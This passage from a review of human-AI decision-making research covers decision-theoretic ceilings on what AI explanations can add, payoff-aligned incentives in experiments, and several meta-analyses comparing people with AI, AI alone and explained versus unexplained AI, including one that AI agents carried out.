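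Given this result, a designer might start by telling people that the AI is less reliable than they think. If most of the loss came from discrimination, it would make more sense to help them recognise blurred photographs as the risky ones. A change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

Measuring losses in payoffs also shows when a wrong reliance level doesn't matter. If the person and the AI were equally accurate on every type of case, any reliance level would give the same expected score.

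### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the AI's inputs and answer can't change the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both. It can't lower the score because the decision-maker can ignore it, and it can't raise the score because they could have worked out the explanation themselves. By the same argument, the AI's answer adds nothing for someone who can make perfect use of its inputs.

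An explanation can help a person who can't fully process a long review or a complicated X-ray, even if it adds no information to what is already there. The total on a shopping receipt helps in the same way. It follows from the prices above it, but most shoppers need it because they can't add up 60 prices at a glance.

How an explanation helps depends on the person's limitations. A heat map may help someone who overlooks part of the input to find it. Someone who sees everything but struggles to decide can compare the highlighted features with those they would have considered important, to judge whether the AI is right. A person who knows nothing about the subject or the AI has no basis for that judgment, so the explanation would have to give them direct information about the answer, such as the probability that it is correct.

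Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the ceiling on improvement is a property of the task, so switching explanation techniques doesn't change it. This holds only if the person can see what the AI saw. A car's obstacle warning may come from a radar reading the driver can't access, in which case the warning could help even an ideal driver.

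Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the ceiling before testing an explanation on people. They measure improvement from the best score anyone could get by making the same choice in every case, which is lower than the 2024 baseline. In an example based on hospital data, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy scores 0.5. An ideal doctor who uses the patients' X-rays and other data scores about 0.12 more than one who makes the same choice for every patient, an improvement of about a quarter. If the improvement had been close to zero, this task would have been a poor test of any explanation.

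The next step is to collect decisions from people who have no explanation and calculate how much of the available information they already use. An explanation can improve their decisions only by helping them use the rest. The last step is a randomised experiment that measures the explanation's effect.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if people can use them to check the AI's answer. A general warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't let anyone check a particular answer, but it may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge.

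### Published experiments compared with their ceilings

Both papers reanalyse a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, but they reach different conclusions because they measure improvement from different starting points. The 2024 analysis started from the accuracy of the AI, which was so much higher than people's that combining their answers could add little. It found that even an ideal decision-maker would barely outperform the AI, so the task was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. The 2025 analysis started from the score of someone who gave the same answer every time, which was only 50% because half the reviews were deceptive, and it found plenty of room for explanations to help.

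Compared with the AI's prediction alone, explanations changed accuracy by these amounts in the 2025 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heat map of important words | +10 points (7 to 13) |
| | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random heat map | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Beer reviews | One-sided | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| | Two-sided | −2 (−3 to −1) |
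| Book reviews | One-sided | +1 (0 to 2) |
| | Two-sided | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The random heat maps produced most of the gain, even though they highlighted words unrelated to the AI's reasoning. Guo, Ustun and Hullman attribute the improvements to how badly people judged deception without explanations. That explains why there was room to improve, but not why random highlights helped. Any highlighting may have made people accept more of the AI's advice, so room to improve doesn't show that an explanation's content was useful.

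The beer and book reviews come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where the comparison group also saw the AI's confidence. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using. The researchers say that their method would have predicted the disappointing results if applied beforehand. The claim is reasonable, but they made it after the results were known.

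Guo and colleagues found that people answering Bansal and colleagues' law-exam questions beat the baseline in every condition but remained well below the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so an explanation that only made people more sceptical would have helped little. However, participants never answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the reanalysis had to use the distribution of people's answers to each question in place of their independent answers.

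The method can also show differences that accuracy alone does not. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest, people were about equally accurate whether they saw the AI's prediction immediately or answered first and then revised. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. These participants' overall level of reliance on the AI was more appropriate, but they were no better at recognising its mistakes.

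### Explaining what people don't already know

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much useful information one party's decisions contain that another's lack. They applied this measure to 5,524 people's judgements of whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the available information value, people's own judgements 15%, and the judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions 30%. People improved with the AI's help but used less than half of the value of its predictions.

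Noticing a flickering face would have improved people's judgements more than it would have improved the AI's. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to draw people's attention to features like this, which the AI already uses but people neglect.

Guo and colleagues built an explanation on this principle and tested it on 421 people who estimated house prices. Each person priced 12 houses alone, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house, including the year of remodelling, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two AIs about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

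One group of participants saw no explanation. A second group saw SHAP values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among the features that contributed to it. A third group saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from people's guesses.

Seeing the estimate of the AI that used all six facts reduced people's error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation and by 5.88 points with SHAP values alone. Adding the highlights to the SHAP values increased the reduction to 6.94 points (95% interval 6.50 to 7.38), about one point more than without an explanation.

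With the other AI, the highlights seem to have hurt performance. Error fell by 5.31 points in the group with highlights, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three groups. If the groups were of similar size, the average for the two without highlights was about 6.3. An explanation that shows what the AI can contribute may distract people when that contribution is small.

The researchers hid the two facts to guarantee that the AI would have information people didn't, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. In real work, it is harder to control how much the AI's information overlaps with a person's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an AI can be valuable to a novice and nearly worthless to an expert who already has the same information. Making that AI more accurate may not help the expert if the improvement only covers what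 the expert already knows.

### What participants are paid to do

A benchmark is fair only if participants are trying to maximise the same payoff that researchers use to judge them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, illustrate payoffs with a person who decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed:

| | No delay | Delay |
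|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If the probability of a delay is 40%, booking is worth −$0.10 on average and not booking is worth +$0.02, so it is better not to book. But 60% of such flights will leave on time, and a researcher who counted correct predictions instead of dollars would mark the decision as a mistake in those cases. With these payoffs, people should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%, whereas someone maximising accuracy should book whenever it is below 50%.

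Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 39 studies in which researchers criticised people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best decision. Seven judged people by the same rule that determined their pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat rate. Randomised studies with these faults can still show that one group did better than another, but they can't show that people decided badly, because participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

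The house-price experiment has a similar fault. Participants' bonuses fell with the square of their error in dollars, but the researchers compared the groups by percentage error. A $30,000 error reduced the bonus by the same amount on a $100,000 house as on a $300,000 one, though it was a 30% error on the first and a 10% error on the second. Participants therefore had reason to concentrate on expensive houses. The comparison between explanations is still informative because every group had the same incentive.

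Bansal and colleagues' study has a similar problem, because nobody could earn its accuracy bonuses by copying the AI. A participant might sensibly have overruled the AI for a chance at a bonus, even when the AI's answer was more likely to be right.

Even a well-matched incentive may be too weak to affect anyone. In the machine-parts example, perfect use of the information raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. At five cents per correct answer, this improvement earns a participant an extra ten cents over 50 decisions. A participant who copies the AI and finishes early may be making a sensible choice. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend calculating before the study whether participants have enough to gain from studying the information.

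### Estimating the distribution of cases

The calculation for the machine parts was easy because the example gave how often the AI and the person were right on each type of photograph. In a real study, researchers must estimate these rates from data, which is hard because most texts and images are unique. If they treat every photograph as its own type, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows every answer. The benchmark in the example would then rise from 84% to 90%, which is the hindsight score the method was meant to avoid.

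The 2024 reanalyses mainly use this inflated estimate. Guo and colleagues repeated them after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate, and reached the same conclusions. But grouping discards detail, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that people who see the original cases may be able to exceed a benchmark based on grouped ones. This applies to their own reanalyses of reviews, because the participants had read the full texts, so those benchmarks are estimates that a person could in principle exceed.

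A ceiling also applies only to the mix of cases in the study. If the photographs of half the machine parts were blurred, the person's judgement would matter more and the best possible score would change.

People may also know things that aren't in the data, such as what a doctor learned by examining the patient. The researchers therefore treat people's decisions as evidence of what they know. If adding those decisions to the AI's inputs raises the benchmark, the researchers use the higher figure. This captures only the knowledge that people already act on, so an explanation that reminded a doctor of a forgotten symptom could raise the doctor's performance above the calculated ceiling.

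### Disagreement about payoffs and ideal decisions

Doctors may consider a missed disease worse in a young patient than in an old one. When researchers can't agree on the payoffs, they can repeat the calculation with many different payoffs and check whether one source of information is always at least as valuable as another. Often neither is, because each is more valuable for some payoffs.

Guo and colleagues also suggest reporting the lowest value that information has across a range of payoffs. If the range is unlimited, this figure will be near zero for almost any task. Someone who fears a missed disease vastly more than an unnecessary biopsy will order the biopsy whatever the X-ray shows, so the X-ray is worth nothing to them. The calculation is more useful if doctors can first agree on a realistic range.

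Another objection is that real people don't reason like ideal decision-makers. Hullman and colleagues reply that they use the ideal as a standard for measuring performance and don't expect people to reach it. But a large gap then shows only how much perfect use of the information would improve performance, and doesn't predict how much of that gap an explanation will close.

They also discuss the concern that a single explicit goal can suppress legitimate differences in what people value. They argue that leaving the goal unstated doesn't reveal those differences reliably, because participants have to guess what the researchers want. Researchers can study what people value directly, but they shouldn't then grade the decisions. Hullman accepts that choosing which decision problem to study remains subjective. Two hospitals with the same AI and patients could therefore correctly calculate different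 ceilings.

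## What the pooled studies show

Most of the experiments described so far tested one or a few tasks, usually with too few people to detect a small explanation effect. A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the results of many experiments, so it can estimate an average effect more precisely than a single experiment can and measure how much results differ between experiments.

### Putting experiments on one scale

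Experiments score performance in different units, so researchers first convert each result into a number without units. *Hedges' g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small groups:

$$g = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}\left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}\right)$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people, and $SD$ is the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

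In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) collected the figures for this calculation from nine articles. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 65 people with explanations got 74% right and 19 people with only the AI's recommendation got 68%. The standard deviation was 11.8 points, so the 6-point gain is 0.51 standard deviations, which the correction lowers to a g of 0.50. In an experiment on choosing insulin doses, people who saw example-based explanations got 73% right and people without explanations got 65%. This gain is only two points larger, but g is 1.36 because people's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

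The number of cases each person judges also affects the effect size, g. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an explanation adds 5 points. If each person judges 500 cases, luck hardly affects the scores and g is about 0.93. With 15 cases each, luck spreads the scores out and g falls to about 0.41, even though the explanation helps just as much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments with as many as 500 different images and as few as 15.

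Researchers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. When they use a *random-effects model*, they assume that the true effect varies between experiments because tasks, people and AI systems differ. They then estimate the average of these true effects. The 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain that average is. A *prediction interval* is wider, because it shows the range in which the true effect of a new experiment would probably fall.

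Differences between the true effects are called *heterogeneity*. The usual measure, *I²*, is the percentage of the variation in results that isn't due to chance in sampling participants. When *I²* is above 90%, the average effect is a poor guide to any particular task.

Several effect sizes can also share one control group. Bansal and colleagues tested five kinds of AI assistance on beer reviews and compared each with the same 100 unaided people. If those people performed unusually badly, all five kinds would look more effective than they were. Schemmer and colleagues therefore treated the 100 people as five groups of 20. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model that accounts for correlation between effect sizes from the same experiment.

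### People with AI compared with people or AI alone

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (human augmentation, g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (no synergy, g = −0.23).

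The results depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At classifying bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

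Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected augmentation or synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that these features "do not impact the effectiveness of human–AI collaboration" and suggest that researchers give them less attention. The evidence is too weak for this conclusion. Their analysis compared effect sizes from conditions with and without explanations, and many of these came from different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems. Those differences could easily hide a gain of one or two points from explanations.

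### An automated meta-analysis of generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, and AI agents do nearly all the work of the meta-analysis. The researchers set the inclusion rules in advance. The agents started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from every paper they accepted. The search repeats on a schedule, so the published estimates will change as new papers appear.

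| Stage | What remained in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Citation search | 15,495 records |
| Screening of titles and abstracts | 2,403 papers |
| Reading of full texts | 420 papers |
| Extraction of results | 1,955 effect sizes |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the screening, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of the three stages, but they call this a sanity check and report no error rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also audited 30 papers per stage. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

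Even if a sample of 30 papers contains no errors, up to about 10% of all the papers could contain one. Wrongly rejected papers are even harder to find. If the screening sample was representative, about 25 of its 30 records were rejections. If 3% of all rejections at this stage were mistakes, or about 390 papers, a sample of 25 would include none of them almost half the time. At the usual acceptance rate for full texts, about 70 of those 390 papers would have belonged in the meta-analysis.

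The two meta-analyses hardly overlap in the studies they cover, but their results are similar:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| I² | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 171 |
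| I² | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The loss against the better performer is less certain in *AutoAnalysis*, because only 9% of the effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone. That 9% comes from 54 experiments, which may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the estimate shrinks to −0.20 but remains significant.

Both meta-analyses may overestimate the gain over people alone, because small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, a pattern called a *small-study effect*. This can arise when researchers publish small experiments only if the results are impressive. It can also have other causes, such as small experiments testing more intensive kinds of help. A standard method for estimating missing studies added none to *AutoAnalysis*, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether any are missing. The comparison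 with the better performer showed no significant small-study effect in either meta-analysis.

### Larger gains where the AI gave an explanation

Unlike the 2024 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* found that people's performance with AI exceeded their performance alone by more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). It reports no such association for synergy.

This result does not establish that explanations caused the larger gains, because the experiments may also differ in how strong the AI was. Suppose one experiment tests a strong AI with explanations, and people's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Another tests a weaker AI without explanations, and accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The gain is 15 points larger with explanations, but people in the first experiment might have reached 80% from the AI's answers alone. This is a realistic concern because *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over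 people alone where the AI was better than people.

Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They examined each characteristic of the experiments separately, so they can't tell whether explanations or something that tends to accompany them made the difference. They also didn't correct for the number of tests, but this is probably the smaller problem. If they tested eleven characteristics, as in 2024, on two outcomes, the Bonferroni limit would be about 0.0023, and a p-value of 0.002 would just pass. Such a correction wouldn't account for other differences between the experiments.

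Answers and explanations are also harder to separate in generative AI. A chatbot that works through a maths problem gives both at once, so an agent had to decide whether to record an explanation. The reported audit results cover averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, but not these decisions.

*AutoAnalysis* also found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), but the same caution applies. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Crowdworkers may pay less attention, or researchers may give them tasks on which AI helps less. If their scores vary more, the same gain in points would also produce a smaller g. Senoner and colleagues compared the groups more directly, and for explanations in particular. Factory workers and crowdworkers inspected the same boards, and heat maps helped both groups about equally.

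### Explained against unexplained AI

A meta-analysis has to pool experiments that compare AI with and without explanations to isolate the effect of the explanations. Schemmer and colleagues found 11 such comparisons, with 999 participants. The average effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data were compatible with a small loss or a modest gain. The prediction interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations in a new experiment could do substantial harm or good.

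Their abstract reports that explainable AI improves performance, but that result comes from a comparison with people working alone (g = 0.59), so it includes the benefit of the AI's answers. They also counted confidence scores as explanations. Two of the 11 comparisons tested only a confidence display, and one of these had the largest weight in the average. Bansal and colleagues' experiments couldn't be included in the direct comparison because everyone with an AI saw its confidence, which counted as an explanation.

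*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) repeated the comparison with three times as many articles (27). It included only experiments in which separate groups made decisions that had a right and a wrong answer, and excluded tasks in which people predicted the AI's answer.

| | Explained AI against people alone | Explained AI against unexplained AI |
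|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Haag's estimate of the explanation effect, 0.09, comes from 68 comparisons and 7,706 participants and is just significant (p = 0.02). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, this effect is slightly less than one percentage point, and the corresponding gain over people alone is about five points. The two estimates come from partly different experiments, so their ratio is approximate, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's answers.

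Single experiments often find nothing because the effect is so small. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group. With 100 people per group, as in Bansal and colleagues' study, the chance is about 10%.

Even this small average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or the exclusion of many participants after the experiment. The explanation effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. The differences between these levels were significant (p = 0.02), although only four studies were at high risk. The low-risk estimate is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.38). Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.06 to 0.16, so the low-risk studies are consistent with a small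 average benefit but not a large one.

Explanations could still help considerably on some tasks, even if they don't on average. I² was 50% in Haag's direct comparison, far lower than in the comparisons with people alone. When he removed the five most extreme comparisons, I² fell to 15% and the average barely changed (0.10). He concludes that a few unusual conditions cause most of the variation. But removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and the exceptions may be the most useful cases to study. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the results.

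Haag limited the analysis to explanations that show important features, similar examples or changes that would alter the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues finished their search in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The direct comparisons therefore provide little evidence about explanations written in ordinary language by current models. *AutoAnalysis* covers those models but doesn't make the direct comparison.

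### Feedback and learning

People can learn when to trust an explanation if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis gives a pessimistic picture because most experiments didn't let participants learn this way. They reviewed its 74 papers and found that only ten studies gave participants *outcome feedback*, meaning the correct answer after a case. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

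The researchers then compared synergy, measured as g:

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The difference between the two rows was 0.60, with a *credible interval* from 0 to 0.94. This is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions. Among experiments without explanations, feedback was not associated with higher synergy. Berger and colleagues interpret these results to mean that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

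The idea is plausible, but there are only ten studies, and none assigned some people to get feedback and others not. The supplement by Berger and colleagues lists only four studies that had both feedback and explanations, and Bansal and colleagues' study contributed the most effect sizes. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Their participants also achieved synergy when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The positive figure for explanations with feedback may therefore reflect their choice of cases.

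Berger and colleagues added other characteristics recorded in the 2024 meta-analysis one at a time to check whether they could account for the result. The direction of the effect stayed the same. But the meta-analysis grouped results only by whether the person or the AI was better, so an AI two points better than people would be in the same group as one 36 points better. This grouping therefore can't rule out the effect of matching.

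Synergy also differs from the effect of explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, as Bansal and colleagues did, and neither team found that explanations improved accuracy. Feedback evidently doesn't make every explanation useful. To test whether feedback increases the effect of explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. They should also report accuracy over time, because an average over 50 cases can hide what people have learned by the end. Only three of the ten studies examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

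### Speed, accuracy and quality on one scale

With Hedges' g, researchers can average gains in response speed, diagnostic accuracy and essay quality, but a gain of 0.5 means something different for each. *AutoAnalysis* reverses the sign for measures where lower is better, such as completion time and errors, so that a positive g always means better performance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality still aren't equivalent for practical decisions.

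For example, an explanation might cut the time per claim from 60 seconds to 50 (standard deviation 20 seconds) and lower accuracy from 80% to 75% (standard deviation 10 points). In large groups, g is 0.5 for speed and −0.5 for accuracy, so the average is zero. The explanation saves time overall if correcting an error takes less than 200 seconds, so an employer who can correct one in a minute should want it, though a hospital should probably reject it.

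Treating every shorter time as an improvement can also penalize careful work, such as the source checking that participants did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers also report time, financial cost and the consequences of different errors. They suggested combined scores that weight errors by the harm they are expected to cause, since a person who prevents a few disastrous mistakes may be worth including even if the AI alone is more accurate on average.

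Schemmer et al. and Haag pooled only the share of correct decisions, which avoided mixing speed with accuracy. But the same response to an explanation can raise this share, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the AI's accuracy. A meta-analysis of the three experiments in the earlier worked example would therefore find heterogeneous effects that average near zero.

A more informative meta-analysis would pool people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice. Few papers report both figures, but researchers can often recover them for two-choice tasks using Schoeffer and colleagues' method.
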